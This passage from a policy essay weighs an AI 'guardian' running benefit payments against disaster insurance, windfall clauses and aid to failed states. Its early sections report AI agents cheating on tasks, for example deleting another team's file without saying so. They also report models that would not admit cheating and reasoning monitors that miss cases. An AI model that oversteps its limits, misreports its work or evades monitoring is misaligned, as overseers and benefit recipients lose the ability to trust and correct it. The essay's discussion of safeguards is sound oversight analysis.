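Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their AI systems to assist in coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. These measures would also help a country with a guardian, but a guardian would make a coup easier, because a plotter could seize one system instead of having to take the treasury, the warehouses and the police.

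The risk of capture also complicates the demand for corrigibility. A guardian that obeys whoever holds the password is easy to correct, but anyone who steals the password can control it. One that decides for itself which orders are legitimate is harder to steal, but it may reject a legitimate order. A sensible compromise is to make the guardian easy to stop but hard to redirect. For example, one court might be able to freeze a new policy within an hour, while changing who receives payments would require a law and a month's delay.

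### How reliable are today's systems?

No current AI is a guardian, but developers would build one with the methods they use now. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

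OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The best result is impressive, but the rates vary so widely that much depends on which model a government buys. The scenarios are not benefit claims, so the rates would not carry over directly. For a sense of scale, the Dutch benefits office handles 8.3 million benefits a year, and 0.8 percent of those would be about 66,000.

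Overseers also need to know when a model has cheated. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese account of the results, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent and adds that reading the models' written reasoning did not catch every case. The institute does not take this as evidence of a humanlike intention to deceive, but for someone supervising a payment system, an inaccurate answer is a problem whatever caused it.

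Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. This is a small, early version of the loss of oversight that Rost describes. Because of this change, Anthropic is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

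Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that training a model on cases resembling a test improved its score but not its behavior in separate audits. Teaching it why some actions are better than others carried over to new situations much better.

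A guardian's most important decisions would come in situations that nobody could rehearse, such as a war or an attempt to replace it. Good behavior in ten million routine payments would be weak evidence of how it would act then. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

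### What the companies promise about human control

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version also says models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

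Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models that puts human control above capability and task completion. THE Journal reported in September that the draft would require a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These commitments to corrigibility are better than leaving the matter unstated, but they describe what the companies want. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网 based on Reuters, says OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases.

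The Spec also sets an order of authority over the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within those applications, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a government ran its benefits on such a model, the benefits office would be a developer or a user, and the company's rules would rank above its instructions. A claimant might be neither a developer nor a user. The model is supposed to consider people its work affects, but that gives her no power to correct it. This order is reasonable for a commercial product, but a guarantor of the floor would need one in which public law ranked above the company.

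### Four safeguards

**A narrow mandate** limits what a bad or captured AI can do. An AI might calculate payments and manage deliveries without controlling the police, the courts or the official statistics. Rost describes three ways such limits erode: legislators hand over more tasks because the AI did the last one well, a crisis pushes it beyond its powers and everyone approves afterward, or the boundaries were vague from the start. A guarantor of food could drift from storing grain to running farms, and then to deciding who may own land.

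Someone other than the AI therefore has to enforce the boundary. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed European Union law on industrial action went beyond what the EU should decide. The European Commission had to review the proposal but was free to keep it. The Commission did not accept the objection, but withdrew the proposal because it lacked support among governments. A guardian's mandate would need a court that could block its expansion.

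**Expiry dates** force people to decide whether they still want the arrangement. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But the limit depended on dictators respecting it, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

Renewal can also become a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979. Such emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and his successors kept renewing this one for more than four decades. With a social floor, legislators also will not let the guardian's mandate lapse if people would go hungry the next day. The payments should therefore have no expiry date, but the AI's authority to run them should expire and pass to a named successor unless legislators vote to renew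 it.

**Divided authority to revoke** protects against capture on both sides. Suppose five bodies, including parliament, the highest court and a citizens' assembly, can each vote to remove the guardian, and each has a 10 percent chance of being under the control of the same conspirators. If those chances are independent, the number of votes required has a large effect:

| Votes needed to remove the guardian | Chance that conspirators can block its removal | Chance that conspirators can remove it by themselves |
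|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring a unanimous vote lets conspirators protect a captured guardian by controlling a single body. Requiring three votes out of five is a good compromise. The figures would be much worse if all five bodies got their information from the guardian, since it could mislead them all at once. They would also be irrelevant if the guardian could ignore the vote, so people rather than the AI must control access to its computers, accounts and warehouses.

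**A reserve that works without the guardian** makes it realistic to remove the guardian. If switching the guardian off would stop everyone's income, people may be too afraid to do it, even if the guardian never threatens them. Paying 10 million people $1,000 a month for three months would cost $30 billion. People would also need reserves of food and medicine, and Finland already stores enough grain for at least six months.

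For people to distribute the reserve of money and grain without the guardian, they need a separate list of recipients, a means of payment that runs on separate computers, and staff who have used both. A country could practice by disconnecting the guardian in a few districts for one month every year and having people run the payments there. The country would have to pay these workers, and they would make some mistakes. But legislators would learn whether they could manage without the guardian before they had to vote on removing it.

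## Who helps when a whole state fails?

The safeguards described so far need a working state, with a court that can hear an appeal or a treasury that can refill an empty fund. Suppose a drought destroys the harvest in three neighboring countries. The first has an honest government with no money. The second has money, but its government is starving a rebellious province. The third has been at war for years and has no effective government. If a donor sends each country $100 million, people in the first will probably eat. In the second, the government may use the money to keep starving the province, and in the third there may be no treasury to receive it.

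### How states insure one another

A government that is only short of money can buy insurance. Disasters rarely strike every country in the same year, so a group of countries can share one reserve. For example, suppose ten islands each have a 5 percent chance a year of a hurricane that costs $100 million. An island on its own would need $100 million in reserve. If each of the ten contributes $20 million, their $200 million is enough unless hurricanes strike three or more of them in one year. The chance of that is about 1 percent if the storms are independent.

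Since 2007, governments have paid premiums into a shared pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF). The pool pays out when modeled losses from a storm's wind, surge or rainfall exceed an agreed level. The money arrives quickly because nobody has to inspect the damage first. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on October 28, 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the pool paid $8 million on November 3 and promised to pay the other $62.8 million of its main payout by November 13.

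Jamaica had several other arrangements, which the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025) describes:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two payouts from the Caribbean pool | $91.9 million |
| Catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a severe enough storm hits | $150 million |
| World Bank credit line agreed in advance | Up to $84 million |
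| Everything available, including savings and other credit | Up to $1.5 billion |

The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of Jamaica's annual output. The pool covered about 1 percent of the damage, and all the arrangements together could cover about 17 percent. That is enough to buy food and restore the water supply while a government looks for the rest of the money.

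A similar pool for job losses caused by AI would be much harder to run. If one new AI model put call centers out of business everywhere, it would be like a hurricane hitting all ten islands at once, and their $200 million would have to cover $1 billion. The pool would need some members that gain from AI, such as countries that make chips. Those countries would have to join before they knew they would gain, because afterward they would have little reason to.

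### The drought that the model missed

In 2015 Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), a pool that the African Union had set up. ARC's model uses satellite data on rainfall to estimate whether a typical crop got enough water, how many people a shortfall would affect, and what it would cost to help them. Malawi would receive up to $30 million if the estimated number of people affected exceeded 1.39 million.

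The rains failed in Malawi, and in May 2016 a committee that included UN agencies found that 6.5 million people there needed food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, so ARC owed Malawi nothing. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, adds that the model placed those people in the center of the country, when the south was worst hit.

Basis risk is insurers' term for the gap between a measured loss and the real one. African Risk Capacity (2016) traced most of this gap to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched to a variety that takes 90. The slower maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but the faster kind cannot. Correcting the assumption raised the estimated number of people affected to about 2 million, and ARC amended the policy and agreed to pay $8.1 million.

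Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016, in time to start distributing food by August. The money came in January 2017 and covered about 2 percent of the $395 million the government needed for its response. Even the maximum payout would have covered less than 8 percent.

Malawi also could not appeal, because ARC had no procedure for reviewing decisions. Officials told Reeves that the government had to bargain for the payment and that the World Bank pressed ARC to pay to protect the reputation of insurance. ARC denied any negotiation. The German government, one of ARC's main funders, did not want a precedent for renegotiating payouts. Its concern was reasonable, because an insurer that pays outside its own rules cannot work out what premium to charge. A better solution is a separate reserve, with published rules, that pays when field surveys clearly contradict the model.

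Reeves concludes that Malawi should have spent its premium on social protection and irrigation instead. One bad case does not prove this, and three of ARC's first four customers together received $26 million for $8 million in premiums. An evaluation on the website of the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, found deep distrust of the model in Malawi and Kenya, but also that the model had improved a good deal within a few years. Malawi later bought insurance again, and AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reports that the country received a payout for the next severe drought.

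A pool that insured countries against AI would face basis risk too. The unemployment rate, the obvious trigger for payouts, could miss much of the lost income because most workers in poor countries hold informal jobs, and someone who loses one usually cannot afford to stay unemployed. If she starts selling fruit by the road for half of what she used to earn, she is still counted as employed.

### When no insurer will take the risk

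Some disasters are too large or too unpredictable for private insurers. The usual model for dealing with them is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents in the United States. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the country's nuclear regulator, sets out who pays:

1. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion or so, at up to about $158 million per reactor.
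3. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether victims need more help.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, describes the third layer as the government's. But Congress has promised only to consider the matter, so the last layer of nuclear coverage is not guaranteed. The first layer has worked well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had fled and replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. The total cost was about $71 million.

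AI companies are now struggling to get insurance, as nuclear companies once did. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage. Insurers are especially afraid that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop.

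A backstop can make companies careless if it is too cheap. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the government used to charge nuclear operators for its protection based on a reactor's power, so the fee gave them no reason to run the reactor more safely. Under his plan, AI developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous experts thought it was. The experts would also predict one another's answers, and the government would reward answers that were more common than predicted. In theory, each expert would then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others did too.

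The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes making developers liable for catastrophic harm without requiring victims to prove negligence. Developers are the right ones to pay for that harm, but a bankrupt company cannot. Trout notes that governments could not pay either after a disaster that threatened human survival.

These schemes would help people if, say, a faulty AI shut down a country's payment system for a month. They would not help a translator who lost her job to an AI that worked perfectly, because nobody has legally wronged her. They also rely on a rich state. For an accident in the United States, an international nuclear treaty it has joined adds only about $57 million.

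### Countries that own no leading AI

Most countries have no company that makes leading AI models. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the income that people in such a country keep from machines and AI depends on how much of it outsiders own:

income kept at home = total income from machines and AI × (1 − share owned by outsiders)

If machines and AI earn 100 in a country and outsiders own 90 percent, people there keep 10. The outsiders could be shareholders in California or an AI that controls its own earnings. In the model, the result for people in the country is the same either way.

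In the model, inequality at home can also fall as outsiders take more of the income from capital, because local owners receive less of it. A government that watched only its inequality figures might think things were going well while the country lost nearly all the gains.

Foreign shareholders are easier to deal with than an independent AI would be. A country can tax their companies' sales, because those companies want customers, and it can sign treaties with their governments. But Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that the countries most exposed to disruption often have the least power to demand a share. She cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030. The Global South excluding China, home to well over half of the world's people, would get $1.7 trillion of that, or about 11 percent. She also expects some factories to return to rich countries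 once robots cost less than the lowest wages.

The South Centre (2026), a research organization of developing countries, says that AI companies already take data from poorer countries to train models. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) calls on the G7, a group of rich democracies, to share the benefits. The most prominent American plans so far would share them only with US citizens. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the gains from AI, points out in *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* that these plans raise questions about international inequality. A country could buy foreign AI shares for its own wealth fund, but one that cannot afford basic health care has little to invest.

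### A promise to share extreme profits

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains across borders is a contract. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise, while it still costs them little, to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rates work like income tax brackets. The right-hand column applies them to the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion:

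| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives | What the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0, as it does not earn this much |

The total is about $488 billion a year, or $49 for each of 10 billion people. If it went to the poorest billion, they would get $488 each, nearly twice what villagers in the Kenyan basic income trial receive in a year.

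O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits would take on an expected cost of about $650 million in today's terms, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They accept that a tax might be better. But a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies, and its money can be spent abroad, whereas governments spend most tax revenue at home.

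No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. Yelizarova thinks the original version is probably no longer adequate, because companies can move, hide or reinvest profits and so stay below the thresholds. The gains may also go to cloud providers, chipmakers and firms that use AI. She would like a global dividend that starts with the poorest communities and gradually raises a worldwide income floor. She considers funding it with shares, taxes or a charge on firms that automate jobs.

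Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an early plan for the organization to hold assets that would belong to all of humanity. There is no windfall yet, and the trust works mainly on preparation. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy proposals and says the trust wants to help countries write their own plans for an economic shock.

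In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a grant for the trust to expand its working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. The list includes no country in Africa or Asia, so a new international group will have to cover the places where a global floor matters most. The trust shares $1 million in cash with 13 other projects, which is very little to start a worldwide safety net.

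### Who could enforce the promise

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, explains why an English court might not help much. Courts ignore losses that they consider "remote speculation," and a judge might view a company's future share of the world economy that way until shortly before the company gained it. Judges can order a company to keep a promise, but not if it was simply a gift. A company could also sell its technology for a lump sum to a buyer who had promised nothing.

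Breaking the promise could therefore be cheaper than keeping it. If a company owes $488 billion and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a court will make it pay in full, refusing has an expected cost of about $146 billion plus legal fees. The analysis suggests fixes including a panel of experts to set damages and a clause that promises shares instead of cash. Handing over the shares at the start would be better still, because the recipients would already own them and would not have to sue.

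Someone also has to bring the case, and a single trust with a legal budget is more likely to do so than 10 billion people who are each owed $49. But the trust would need the company's home government to help it collect, and that government would have its own plans for the money. It could tax the profits first, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a clause might excuse companies if the combined burden of taxes and payments became too heavy. People in Malawi would then depend on a foreign parliament in which nobody represents them.

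### Hostile and collapsed governments

An insurance payout does little for people if their government will not spend it on them. One answer is to insure an aid agency as well. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, buys "replica" policies from ARC, which pay the agency when a similar policy pays the government. In 2024 it bought them for 10 countries, with total coverage of $47.8 million.

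Somalia shows how this can work where the state is weak. *Somalia secures $5.5m drought parametric payout from ARC* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports that 62.7 percent of the money went to the government, 21.5 percent to a network of charities and 15.8 percent to the WFP. Together they had helped more than 153,000 people by May. If one of the three had failed, the other two could have carried on, but the payout came to only about $36 per person helped.

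Cash can also reach people under a government that donors refuse to deal with. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the economist Michael Callen and three colleagues ran a randomized trial of digital payments to very poor households headed by women. The women ate better and their mental health improved. Nearly all of them used the money, and careful checks found no sign that anyone had diverted it. Delivering each dollar cost less than 7 cents.

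That is strong evidence for cash, but the Taliban allowed the payments. A government that wants to starve a province can shut down its phone network, arrest the shopkeepers or close the roads, and money is of little use where there is no food to buy. In Yemen in 2019, the WFP suspended part of its aid in areas under Houthi control because the authorities would not let it check who was receiving the food. The agency had to choose between feeding fewer people and risking that its food would support the war. Neither more money nor a better payment system would have removed that choice. Outsiders can negotiate, impose sanctions or send troops, but all three often fail. A worldwide AI guardian would fill this gap, but it would hold power that nobody could take away.

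In a collapsed state, no one is running the clinics, even if aid can get in. Cash lets a family buy rice, but it doesn't replace a vaccination program or a way to settle land disputes. Outside agencies can pay nurses and teachers directly, as they did in Afghanistan after 2021, to keep services running until a government can take them over again.

All this depends on donors, who are not obliged to give. Aid from richer states fell by nearly a quarter in 2025. In 2024, the United States had provided more than 40 percent of the humanitarian funding that the UN tracked. Agencies that looked like separate guarantors therefore shared a major source of money, and one government's change of policy was enough to cut rations in many countries at once.

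### The price of outside help

A government that runs out of money usually turns to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which attaches conditions to its loans. Around 2000, after pressure from the IMF and the World Bank, Malawi cut its farm subsidies and sold off its grain reserves. A drought followed in 2001–02. Reeves reports that some people think these policies contributed to thousands of deaths. The IMF has replied that it recommended a smaller reserve, but that the government sold almost all of the grain.

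In 2005 a new government brought back large subsidies for fertilizer and seed. Harvests rose, and Malawi became a net exporter of maize. But the program depended on good rains, and ten years later it still took a fifth of all social spending, so the IMF had reason to worry about the cost. Either policy was defensible, but the people who would go hungry if it failed had little say in the choice. A senior official told Reeves that donors held great power over Malawi's policies and budget.

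Bypassing a government has a similar effect. After officials stole public money in the Cashgate scandal, donors stopped paying into Malawi's budget, and charities and development agencies continued to run much of the country's aid. The donors were protecting the money from theft, but the government cannot set the priorities of aid projects run this way. A voter who wants a clinic instead of a seed program therefore cannot get one by electing a different government.

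Some conditions are much easier to justify than others. ARC releases a payout only after it has approved the government's plan for reaching the people affected. This constrains officials for the benefit of recipients without restricting farm policy. Many IMF programs now include a minimum for social spending, but it is usually a target that a government can miss without losing its loan. Making the minimum binding would give the poorest people a stronger claim on the money their country borrows.

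People who depend on international help would need somewhere to complain. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes at the IMF, and Malawi has less than 0.1 percent. In 1993 the World Bank set up a panel to hear from people who say its projects have harmed them. The IMF has an office that evaluates its work, but a Malawian farmer cannot bring a case there.
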